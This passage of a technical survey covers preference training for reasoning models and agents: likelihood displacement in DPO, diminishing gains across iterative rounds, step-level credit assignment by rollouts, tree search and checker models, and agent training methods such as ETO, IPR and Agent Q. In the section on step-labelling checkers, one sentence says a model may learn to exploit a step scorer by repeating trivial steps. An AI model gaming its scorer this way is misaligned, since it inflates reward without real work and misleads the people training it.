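The same weights produce every output, so a training step that makes the loser less likely also makes similar texts less likely, often including the winner. This would not happen if training could set each output's score separately, because raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's would then always make the winner more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement. Their analysis of a simplified model shows that the winner's probability tends to fall more when the winner's internal representation is closer to the loser's.

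They produced the effect with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. When they trained OLMo-1B, a smaller model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. Accuracy does not suffer if the probability moves from one correct solution to another, but the probability can just as well move to a wrong answer that nobody sampled.

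Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) offer a further reason in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker goal, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The best policy for that goal cuts every response in the dataset, including the winners, to at most $1/e$ (37%) of its reference probability if some response outside the dataset earns at least as much reward. This condition is easy to meet with an answer key, because almost any problem has other correct traces, so nothing in the loss itself keeps the winners' probabilities from falling.

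The extra term makes training favour the case in which the winner gains probability. In the example with log-ratios of −4 and −9, the winner's log-probability is −12, so the extra term is 0.30 and the total loss is 0.774. With log-ratios of +2 and −3, the total is 0.624.

In the gradient, DPO's weights on the winner and the loser both start at β × 0.5 = 0.05 and fall to 0.0047 at a margin of 3. The extra term adds a constant $\alpha/|y_w|$ on the winner's side, which is 0.025 for a 40-token trace and 0.005 for a 200-token one. It therefore matters more later in the round, as DPO's weights shrink. It also favours short traces, a side effect that Lanchantin and colleagues noticed in their own training.

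It is less clear how well this remedy works in practice. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about financial filings, using a length-normalised DPO loss and an extra term with a weight of 0.5. The winners' probabilities stayed roughly level, and more than 96% of the margin came from lowering the losers' probabilities. The extra term may have kept the winners' probabilities level, but Yuan did not run the same training without it. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests, removing the pairs whose winner and loser were most alike worked better than adding a similar term.

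Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from the term on mathematics. They explain that their winners' log-probabilities did not fall much, so there was little to correct. Their runs also refreshed the samples far more often than once per round. It is probably sensible to record the winners' log-probabilities during training, which takes almost no extra work, and add the term if they fall.

### Iterative DPO on newer models

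Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, ran the cycle on newer and smaller models using plain DPO. They began with a single round, sampling eight traces for each MATH training problem and pairing a random right trace with a random wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7 to 63.0 and Qwen2.5-3B's from 49.0 to 53.7, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 25.4 to 25.7.

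Tu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models already tended to check their work, which training could reinforce, and that the Llama model did not. They did not test this explanation. The Llama model was also much weaker to begin with, and Lanchantin and colleagues did improve its instruction-tuned version with DPO.

In a three-round experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers chose the preference pairs using a learned model that scores each reasoning step, and they retrained this scorer between rounds. The average score rose from 56.7 before training to 62.7 after the first round, 64.0 after the second and 65.8 after the third.

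For their main result, they went back to using the answer key. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical training, for six rounds on 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Its average on five tests, including olympiad-level ones, rose from 32.0 to 48.2. Two models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, also on 8,000 problems, averaged 48.8 and 47.7. These differences are too small to rank the methods. One of the five tests, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises a model's average by 0.67.

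The difference in compute was much larger. Each round took two to two and a half hours of sampling and one hour of training on four A800 graphics processors, so the whole run finished in about a day. Tu and colleagues estimate that the run would take three days on a single processor. The model that averaged 48.8 needed a day and a half on 32 H100 processors, which are faster than A800s.

Some of the improvement may come from tidier output. In one example from Tu and colleagues, the base model answers the question and then poses and solves unrelated problems, while the trained model answers, checks once with Python code and stops. The researchers also counted uses of "Let's" as a rough sign of self-checking phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate", and found that the average rose from 1.5 to 2.2 per response. Since the base model already used such phrases, they conclude that DPO strengthened an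 existing behaviour rather than creating a new one.

Scores had almost stopped rising after three rounds. The researchers therefore raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 for rounds 4 and 5, and to 1.2 for round 6, to get more varied traces. They report further gains from this, but warn that DPO lacks the exploration needed to keep improving over long training.

### Why the gains shrink

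On GSM8K, the four rounds of Pang and colleagues added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 percentage points. Having fewer errors left to fix explains only part of this decline, because each round also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors. Round 1 removed 39% of them, round 2 18%, round 3 14% and round 4 under 3%.

Part of the reason is that a better model produces fewer failures to contrast with its successes. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in round 1 to 11,000 in round 2 and 5,000 in round 3, even though the researchers raised the temperature for round 3. With 20 pairs per question, 5,000 pairs could come from as few as 250 of the 7,700 training questions. Without human solutions to serve as winners, training also loses every question that is still too hard for the model, and the model has the most left to learn from those.

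A shortage of pairs cannot explain the GSM8K results, though, because every round had 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Pang and colleagues point instead to the fixed set of prompts. New traces for the same 7,500 problems repeat much of what the model has already learned from them.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, give a mathematical account of such a limit for training that imitates only correct traces. If $V_t$ is the model's success rate at round $t$, then, leaving out a small correction, they prove that with high probability

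$$V_{t+1} \geq 1 - \gamma - \frac{C}{\sqrt{V_t}}$$

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and $C$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. A higher success rate yields more correct traces to train on, which improves the next model. With γ = 0.05, C = 0.2 and a starting rate of 30%, the guaranteed success rates after each of four rounds are 58%, 69%, 71% and 71%. Most of the gain comes in the first two rounds, and the guarantee never goes above about 71%. With the same γ and $C$, a model that starts below about 5% has no guarantee of improving. Four times as many questions would halve $C$ and raise the 71% limit to about 84%.

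These figures are lower bounds, so a real model may do better. Training on preference pairs also differs from the imitation that Liu and colleagues analyse, because a higher success rate produces more preferred examples but fewer rejected ones.

Repeated rounds may also stop helping once they have drawn out the abilities a model already has. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) compared repeated imitation, repeated DPO and alternating between the two on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. For one of the models, Mistral-7B, they collected the test problems that the first fine-tuned version had failed but later versions solved. The first version solved nearly all of these when given up to 64 attempts at each. The later rounds had mostly made the model more reliable on problems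 it could already solve with enough attempts.

Mistral-7B's outputs also became less varied over the rounds, among both right and wrong answers. If all thirty traces take the same approach, there is little to compare in the next round. When Wu and colleagues trained this model on GSM8K and tested it on MATH algebra problems, repeated DPO raised the overall score but widened the gap between scores on the easiest and hardest problems.

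They also found that the share of the first version's samples that are correct roughly predicts which method will do best. When more than half were correct, repeated DPO or the alternating method scored highest, and when half or fewer were, repeated imitation usually did. This rule fits 11 of their 12 combinations of model and task.

More detailed feedback can delay the limit but not remove it. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) used the method of Pang and colleagues to train a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite computer-checked proofs, for example to make them shorter. Their verifier scores how much each valid proof improves on the original, so they can pair a better valid proof with a worse one and do not depend on invalid ones. They also carry old samples over into each new round. The average reduction in proof length, counted in steps, rose from 0.24 before training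 to 0.27, 0.32 and 0.33 in the first three rounds, then fell to 0.30 in the fourth. Ahuja and colleagues think the model had already learned the most common and useful rewrites.

Other forms of self-training follow the same course. In *EvoCoT* (2025), a model writes reasoning for questions whose answers it is given. This stopped helping most models after one or two rounds, and Llama-3.1-8B got worse after the second. In *Better, Faster* (2026), five rounds of STaR on medical questions raised accuracy at first and then lowered it, perhaps because the model overfitted to easy examples. A version that collected more hard examples kept improving, but by less each round. Since an extra round can do harm, Ahuja and colleagues trained until the score on held-out proofs began to fall and then kept the best earlier model, which came from round 3 for two of their three goals and from round 2 for the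 third.

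## Assigning credit to individual reasoning steps

Most of the training rounds described so far give each trace a single label. If a model writes nine sound steps and then a bad one that makes the answer wrong, the loss lowers the probability of all ten. In reinforcement learning, working out which actions led to a result is called credit assignment. Misplaced blame averages out only partly over many samples, so researchers have looked for ways to assign credit more precisely. Their methods differ in what they label, where the labels come from and how often the labels are wrong.

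### Judging only the response

The option that takes the least work is to leave the thoughts unlabelled and select them by their effect on the response, as *Thinking LLMs* does with a method called Thought Preference Optimization. In each round, the chat model receives 5,000 new instructions and writes eight outputs for each, with thoughts followed by a response. A program removes the thoughts, and a judge model scores only the responses. For each instruction, DPO then trains the model to prefer the output with the best response over the one with the worst, with the thoughts included in both.

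The model did best when prompted to write a draft and evaluate it before responding. The table lists AlpacaEval win rates for training with this prompt and for the same training without thoughts.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 16.4 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| Direct response | 24.9 | 37.6 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 48.4 |

The model that writes thoughts starts well behind the one that doesn't, and takes two rounds to overtake it. Its lead then shrinks from 7.3 points in round 3 to 2.4 in round 4, so the measured benefit depends on when training stops. On Arena-Hard, a second test of instruction following, the best scores were 37.3% with thoughts and 33.0% without. The thoughts also became 30% shorter over four rounds, without any instruction to shorten them.

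A useless thought gets a good label whenever a good response happens to follow it. The labels also reflect the judge's faults. Judges tend to favour long responses, so the researchers had to subtract a length penalty from the scores to stop responses growing from round to round. On GSM8K, the starting model scored 69.7% when told to give only the answer. Training on direct responses lowered this to 51.3%, and the models trained to think did worse still. The researchers attributed this to their training instructions, only 2.2% of which were mathematical.

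### Estimating a prefix's value by rollouts

Where a program can check the answer, rollouts can help to locate the error. The program cuts a trace off after some step, has the current model finish it $n$ times, and counts the successes. The result estimates the value of that prefix, which is the probability that the model will reach a right answer from there:

$$\hat V = \frac{\text{successes}}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\hat V(1-\hat V)}{n}}$$

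In the Natalia problem, the model might begin with "Half of 48 is 24" or "Half of 48 is 22". If 7 of 8 rollouts from the first step reach the correct answer, 72, and only 2 of 8 from the second do, their estimated chances of success are 0.875 and 0.25, so the first step becomes the winner and the second the loser. Some rollouts from the wrong step still reach 72 because the model occasionally notices the mistake or makes a second one that cancels it.

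The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the true value. It is 0.12 for the first step, 0.15 for the second and 0.19 for the difference between them. The observed difference of 0.625 is more than three times its standard error. If the two steps were equally good, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time. A result of 5 successes against 4 would give a difference of 0.125 with a standard error of 0.25, which is too small a difference to tell the steps apart. Each step would need about 124 rollouts for a true difference of that size to equal two standard errors.

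Running eight rollouts after each of the first nine steps of a ten-step trace generates as much text as 36 complete traces. Even if a step's value were known exactly, it would not measure whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a high value if the model usually repairs it, and a sound step gets a low value if it leads towards a method the model cannot carry out. The values also go out of date as training changes the model.

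Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, use just one rollout per label. They try to stop reasoning models from abandoning promising lines of thought. They split a trace into thoughts wherever a paragraph opens with a phrase such as "alternatively", or wherever the model's uncertainty about the next token is high on both sides of a paragraph break. They then give the model the question and one of these thoughts, and have it continue to an answer while suppressing words like "wait" and "but". If the answer is right, the continuation becomes the preferred response, and whatever the model originally wrote after that thought becomes the rejected one.

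The winner is usually much shorter than the loser, so the researchers use a loss based on the log-probability per token, with no reference policy:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, T) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, T) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $T$ is the thought and $\gamma$ is the lead the winner should have. Across four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, training shortened the output by 19% to 35% on average and raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points.

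A model trained this way might stick to its first thoughts even when they are wrong. Peng and colleagues tested this by starting models off with first thoughts that another model had judged to be wrong. The trained Qwen3-8B reached the right answer 26.6% of the time, compared with 23.5% before training, and wrote about a third less.

The benefit depended on the loss as well as the labels. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the average output length in tokens was:

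| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,385 | 4,724 |
| DPO on thoughts | 4,428 | 4,594 |
| Per-token loss on whole traces | 4,049 | 2,908 |
| Per-token loss on thoughts | 2,691 | 2,139 |

The finer labels made almost no difference with DPO. The per-token loss accounts for most of the saving on the larger model, but on the smaller one it had little effect without the finer labels. A single rollout is a weak test of whether a thought is promising, since a thought that leads to the right answer 30% of the time will pass 30% of the time.

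### Pairing sibling steps in a search tree

A search tree organises this sampling. The model writes several candidates for the next step, extends some of them, branches again, and continues until it reaches answers. Candidates that follow the same prefix are siblings, and they make natural preference pairs because nothing differs before the step itself. DPO can treat the prefix $p$ as part of the prompt:

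$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho(s_w) - \beta\rho(s_l)\big), \qquad \rho(s) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x, p)}$$

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) assigns credit to individual steps without an answer key. The model proposes ten candidate steps at a time and rates each one itself as "likely" or "impossible" to help with the question. The search keeps the five best and continues from them. After it selects a path to an answer, the method treats each step on that path as preferred over the other candidates proposed from the same point.

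This method raised average accuracy by 4.3 points across seven datasets covering question answering, fact checking and arithmetic, in tests with three models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the models to imitate the chosen paths gained 2.7 points less. Models trained with the method were about as accurate as the tree search that had produced their training data, and answered 57.5 times faster because they no longer had to search.

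In an ablation on one question-answering dataset, Zhang and colleagues paired whole paths instead of steps. Accuracy fell by a relative 4.6%, to below that of imitation. They attribute the drop to DPO's gradient, which cancels for the opening steps that both paths share. These steps made up 28% of the text in the pairs. Lin and Han consider this cancellation an advantage because it concentrates training on the steps that decide the result. Pairing sibling steps avoids the conflict because each opening step has its own pair at its own level of the tree.

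The weakness is that the model rates its own steps, so a wrong step that it is confident about becomes a winner. However, the ratings of individual steps may not have mattered much. Using only the lowest-rated siblings as losers worked about as well as using all of them, which suggests that most of the information came from which path the search finally chose.

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, add an answer key and a more careful search, modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero. The search keeps two numbers for every step: $Q$, its estimated value, and $N$, the number of times the search has visited it. Each pass starts at the current prefix and moves down the tree, always choosing the step $a$ with the highest

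$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s')}$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $s'$ is the text with the step added, $p$ is the model's length-adjusted probability for the step and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours steps that the search has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, the model adds new candidates and continues to an answer. The program scores the answer +1 or −1, adds the model's own confidence that the solution is on track, and uses the result to update $Q$ and $N$ for every step on the way back up. After five passes, the siblings with the highest and lowest $Q$ form a pair.

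Some of these pairs rest on thin evidence, so Xie and colleagues soften their labels by visit counts, a form of label smoothing:

$$-(1-\alpha)\log \sigma(m) - \alpha \log \sigma(-m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l}$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin. With 6 visits to the winner and 2 to the loser, α is 0.25. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ is 0.75, at a margin of $\ln(6/2)$ or 1.10, and beyond that point training stops pushing the two steps apart. With equal visits the best margin is zero, so the pair teaches the model nothing. If the search visited the loser more often, the formula reverses the preference.

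The method raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B from 75.9% to 80.7% on GSM8K, from 28.9% to 32.2% on MATH and from 60.6% to 76.4% on ARC-Challenge. It also led to longer reasoning, which did not always help. When asked what increases in the atmosphere when people clear a rainforest, the trained model correctly reasoned that the felled trees release carbon, but then went on to consider extra plant growth and answered "oxygen".

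*MobileIPL* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of reasoning steps for an agent that operates a phone. Before each action, the agent describes the screen, reasons about what to do, decides on an action and locates the place to tap. Sampling three continuations at each branching takes about 27 rollouts per action. A program compares each final action with the one in a recorded demonstration and gives partial credit for a near miss. It then scores each earlier step by averaging the scores below it, with a discount. The labels therefore apply to the agent's reasoning, although step-level training can also target the actions themselves.

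Three samples per branch is very few. If one thought leads to the right action 60% of the time and its sibling 40%, then with three pass-or-fail rollouts per thought, the two tie 28% of the time and the worse one scores higher 18% of the time. About a quarter of the untied pairs are therefore labelled wrongly. Huang and colleagues keep only pairs whose values differ by more than a third. In this example, ignoring the discount, that filter cuts the share of wrong labels to 15% but discards nearly three-quarters of the comparisons.

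Over four rounds, the share of correct actions on AITZ, a collection of recorded phone tasks, rose from 55.4% to 69.2%. But the first round lowered accuracy on button presses from 58% to 23%, because only 1.6% of the preference pairs involved them. Their share grew in the next round, and accuracy on them had recovered to 52% by the fourth.

### Labelling steps with a separate checker

Another model can also mark the steps directly. For Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct compares a trace with a reference solution and marks each step right or wrong. This avoids the rollouts, and the label concerns the correctness of the step itself. The loss is the usual KTO loss on the whole trace plus a second KTO loss on the separate steps:

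$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} + \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_s - v(x, s_k)\right]$$

The step value $v(x, s_k)$ has the same form as the value of a trace, but uses the log-ratio of step $s_k$ alone and a reference point calculated for steps.

In the earlier example of a failed trace with nine good steps and one bad one, the first loss pushes all ten steps down, while the second pushes the good steps up and the bad one down. If the training program sums the step losses over the trace and weights both losses equally, the pushes are equally strong at the start of training, so they cancel on the good steps and reinforce each other on the bad one.

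Three rounds of Step-KTO raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 from 53.4% to 63.2%. On the same problems, Pang and colleagues' method reached 58.2% after one round but fell to 55.4% by the third. Step-KTO scored 59.4% after one round, compared with 56.8% for Step-DPO, an earlier method that finds the faulty step and pairs it with a sampled correct replacement.

Lin and colleagues also had a different model look for errors in solutions whose final answer was right. It found errors in 27.3% of these solutions before training and in 19.9% after three rounds of training with step labels. KTO on final answers alone reduced the share to 21.1%, so step labels account for only a small part of the improvement. Faulty reasoning became less common in this experiment even without step labels, although training on final answers can reinforce it.

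The checker needs reference solutions, which many tasks lack. Its mistakes also go straight into the training data. A model may also learn to exploit a step scorer, for instance by repeating trivial steps.

### Whether finer labels are worth the cost

Four of these works compare labels on steps or thoughts with labels on whole traces, keeping the model and most of the training the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

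| Work | Test | Steps or thoughts | Whole traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | GSM8K | 80.7 | 79.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | MATH | 32.2 | 32.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | ARC-Challenge | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | CommonsenseQA | 74.8 | 63.1 |
| Lin and colleagues | MATH-500 | 63.2 | 60.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, round 1 | AITZ | 65.4 | 60.3 |
| Peng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
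| Peng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 64.6 | 60.8 |

Finer labels usually helped, but often only slightly. The lead in the *Step-KTO* experiment was 13 problems out of 500, and the lead on AIME was about one problem out of 30. The gain on CommonsenseQA was large, but the same model scored 79.3% when fine-tuned to answer directly, without reasoning.

The accuracy of the labels seems to matter at least as much as their granularity. When Xie and colleagues supplied reference solutions during the search, the share of correct training labels rose from 81.2% to 97.9%, and the MATH score rose from 32.2% to 34.7%. This 2.5-point gain on MATH was larger than the gain from step labels on either mathematics test, although the reference solutions also gave the model good steps to learn from. Without an example answer for comparison, the model's ratings of its own MATH solutions separated right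 from wrong no better than chance.

The finer labels also take more computing to produce. The search took about two minutes per problem, or 30 days on one A100 processor for all 24,000 problems, though 30% of them were usually enough. Xie and colleagues gave the whole-trace method a similar computing budget, so the small differences on GSM8K and MATH are a fair measure of what the search added. Results for the phone agent are more favourable. On AITZ, its thinking-level training scored 69.2% with about 27 rollouts per action, compared with 66.3% for GRPO with 8. GRPO might have done as well with more rollouts, but when Huang and colleagues gave both methods the same computing resources on AndroidControl, another set of phone tasks, GRPO still scored 2.9 points lower.

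Labels on whole traces can also assign credit to individual steps. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, first released in 2025, prove that GRPO does this whenever traces in a group share an opening. Suppose the model writes eight traces for the Natalia problem. Five begin "Half of 48 is 24", and four of those reach 72. The other three begin "Half of 48 is 22", and all of them fail. The average reward is 0.5. GRPO subtracts this average from each trace's reward and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5, so correct traces get a weight of +1 and wrong ones get −1.

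The good opening receives four pushes up and one push down, a total of +3. A scorer that rewarded this opening with its success rate of 0.8 would produce the same total, because each of the five traces would have a weight of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. The bad opening gets −3 either way. The trace that began well and then failed counts against its sound first step, but the four successes outweigh it. In effect, the group provides rollouts from every opening its members share, without extra sampling.

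DPO has a similar effect at the start of a round, when all pairs have equal weight. Pairing each of the four right traces with each of the four wrong ones pushes the good opening up 16 times and down 4 times.

The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens in the group equally. It also shows that GRPO gives a step more weight when more traces share it, regardless of the step's merit. Sullivan and Koller add a factor to correct this flaw, and report better scores on reasoning tests and training that is about twice as fast.

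This built-in credit applies only as far as the traces match token for token. Shared openings were common when Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, but once a trace diverges from all the others, its remaining steps share a single label. Separate step labels therefore probably help most late in a long trace, where rollouts also need the least compute because the model has little left to write.

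## Training plans and agent behaviour on results from an environment

An agent's trace includes text that the model did not write, because a simulator, website or code interpreter replies to each command before the model writes again. Those replies have to be left out of the loss. Luck can also affect the result. Success takes many turns, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the attempt. An agent that chooses correctly 95% of the time gets through 5 turns without a mistake in 77% of attempts, but through 14 turns in only 49%.

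Researchers have tried two main designs. In one, a single model writes the thoughts and issues the commands, and training changes both. In the other, a planner writes a plan for a separate executor, and training favours the plans the executor succeeds with.

### Skipping the environment's replies

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, adapt DPO and KTO to models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. A trace is now a sequence $y = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_H)$, where $a_h$ is everything the model writes at turn $h$, reasoning and code alike, and $o_h$ is the interpreter's reply. With $s_h$ for the prompt and all the text before turn $h$, the log-ratio of the trace becomes

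$$\rho(y) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)}$$

The environment's replies are part of $s_h$, so the model receives them as input, but the sum has no term for the probability of generating them. Multi-turn DPO uses this sum in the ordinary DPO loss, and multi-turn KTO uses it in KTO's value function. The training code masks the replies by giving their tokens a label that the loss ignores.

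The true probability of a reply depends on the code the interpreter received, not on which policy wrote it, so it would cancel out of the ratio. The language model's predicted probability of the reply does not cancel, because training changes it. The earlier pair, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, has a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474 at β = 0.1. If the loss also counted the replies, and the model had learned to predict the winner's replies better and the loser's worse, the replies might add log-ratios of +4 and −6. The margin would then be 1.5 and the loss 0.201, although the model's own writing had not improved. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ in the gradient would fall from 0.38 to 0.18, so the training signal on the model's own writing would also be weaker.

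Xiong and colleagues measured the effect of masking on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training each for three rounds. With DPO, masking added 1.1 to 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.2 to 2.4 points on MATH. With KTO, it added 0.4 to 1.6 points. They noticed that badly written code sometimes produced long, strange output, and think that learning to predict this output harmed the model's reasoning.

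The best of the four models, Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters, gained 2.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH over the three rounds of multi-turn DPO, finishing at 86.3% and 54.5%. As in the work on plain reasoning, training mostly made the models succeed more often on problems they could already solve. With more than 16 attempts per problem, they solved about as many problems before training as after it.

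### When luck decides the result

The masked loss follows from the usual training goal only if the environment is predictable. Let $V_h(s)$ be the value of a position $s$ at turn $h$, meaning the expected reward from there under the best policy, less the KL penalty still to come. Xiong and colleagues work backwards from the last turn and find that the reward of a trace is

$$r(x,y) = \beta\rho(y) + V_1(x) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_h}V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\Big]$$

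where ρ is the log-ratio of the best policy. The term $V_1(x)$ does the job of $\beta \log Z(x)$ in ordinary DPO. It is the same for both traces, so the subtraction removes it. Each bracket compares the position after the actual reply with the average over all the replies that could have come, so it measures luck. An interpreter gives the same output whenever it runs the same code, which makes every bracket zero and leaves only the log-ratios.

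Suppose an agent searches an online shop in two traces, using different but equally good queries. The right product has an even chance of being in stock, and the agent always succeeds when it is. If the product is in stock in the first trace and sold out in the second, the value after the search is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, with an average of 0.5. The bracketed terms are then +0.5 and −0.5, so luck accounts for the whole difference in reward and the correct margin is zero. Multi-turn DPO omits these terms and increases the margin anyway, which teaches the model to prefer one query's wording even though both queries are equally good.

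Xiong and colleagues say that their method does not directly apply to agents in random environments or against opponents that adapt. In those settings, training would need another network to estimate the values and adjust the margin for each pair. A simulator that always gives the same response to the same commands avoids this problem. Most of the work below uses the ordinary loss whether or not the environment is predictable in this way, and some of it averages over repeated attempts, which reduces but does not eliminate the effect of luck.

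### Pairing an agent's failures with expert traces

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) presents Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO). ETO first fine-tunes a model to imitate expert traces, in which a thought precedes each action. The agent then attempts every training task once. If its reward differs from the expert's, the trace with the higher reward becomes the winner and the other the loser. DPO trains the agent on these pairs, with the model from the start of the round as the reference policy, and the improved agent attempts the tasks again in the next round.

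They tested it on ALFWorld and two other environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop that scores a purchase by how well the product's attributes and price match the request. ScienceWorld is a text simulator of elementary-school science experiments that gives partial credit for subgoals. Expert traces average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld and 14.4 in ScienceWorld. The table gives average rewards, out of 100, for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The ScienceWorld and ALFWorld columns cover task variations absent from training, such as boiling lead when the training task was to boil water.

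| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Imitating expert traces | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitating the agent's own successes as well | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| Imitation, then ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from imitation. ETO's further gain was largest on ScienceWorld, at 12 points. On ALFWorld, ETO completed 7 more tasks out of 134 than imitation alone. Song and colleagues attribute PPO's poor result to instability, made worse on ALFWorld by its all-or-nothing reward. PPO's result does not show that policy-gradient methods in general do badly on such tasks.

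The preferred traces in ETO's training pairs come mostly from experts, so training without an expert is a harder test of whether an agent can learn from results. The researchers tried this on WebShop with the untrained model, which scored 17.9. They let it explore at temperature 1 and paired its better attempts with its worse ones. ETO alone lowered the score to 12.5, imitating the agent's own successes raised it to 48.4, and ETO after that imitation raised it to 51.2. Pang and colleagues similarly found that, on mathematics, contrasting good traces with bad ones helped when training also raised the probability of the good ones.

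Repeated rounds of training helped less than they did for mathematics. Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and fell in the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second and third left the agent below its starting point. Song and colleagues suggest that the agent overfitted because every round used the same tasks and expert traces.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

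ETO treats a failed attempt as if it had gone wrong from the first action. Song and colleagues also tried pairing single actions. They gave the agent the expert's opening turns, let it choose the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. With ETO's usual settings, this reduced the WebShop score from 63.1 to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β brought the score to 62.8, still no better than imitation. One final reward was probably too unreliable a measure of a single action.

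Iterative step-level Process Refinement (IPR) evaluates each action using several rollouts. It was introduced in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* by Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind multi-turn DPO. IPR also starts from an expert's opening turns and lets the agent continue. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned agent then finishes the task five times from the expert's next action and five times from the agent's. IPR treats the agent's action as a mistake if its average reward is lower by more than a set threshold and the agent's attempt also ended worse than the expert's. The rest of the expert's trace then becomes the winner and the rest of the agent's attempt the loser. The threshold for ALFWorld is 0.5, so the expert's action needs at least three more successes out of five.

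The loss adds up three parts: DPO on these partial traces, DPO on whole traces as in ETO, and imitation of the winners. With Llama-2-7B, it gave these average rewards:

| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL (database queries) | ALFWorld, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert traces | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.4 |
| PPO with step rewards | 64.0 | 60.2 | 69.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
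| IPR without the partial-trace pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| IPR without imitation | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

Removing the imitation part hurt performance the most, as would be expected if correct actions are rare among possible actions and training makes them less likely along with the mistakes. The scores for ETO and IPR are each the best over several rounds, which makes both methods look better. On WebShop, IPR scored 63.6 after one round and did not pass ETO's best score until the third. It peaked in the fourth round and fell to 68.1 in the fifth.

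The researchers checked their WebShop labels against a hand-made rule for scoring its pages. At best, 82% of the pairs agreed with the rule, so nearly a fifth may have been the wrong way round. The labels were more accurate when a more capable agent did the rollouts and when there were more rollouts. IPR took three times as long to train as ETO and scored about four points higher on WebShop and InterCodeSQL and two points higher on ALFWorld.

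### Agent Q on a live website

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent to book restaurant tables on the real OpenTable site. The agent writes a plan at the start, then a thought, a command and a short explanation at each step. Training uses the combined probability of all this text, so results change the plan and thoughts as well as the commands. Web pages can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so the agent keeps its own past text but only the current page.

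A tree search, similar to the one Xie and colleagues used for reasoning steps, collects the training data. At each page the model proposes several actions, and a frozen copy of the model ranks them by how useful they look. The value of an action is a weighted average

$$Q = \alpha\,\tilde Q + (1-\alpha)\,\hat Q$$

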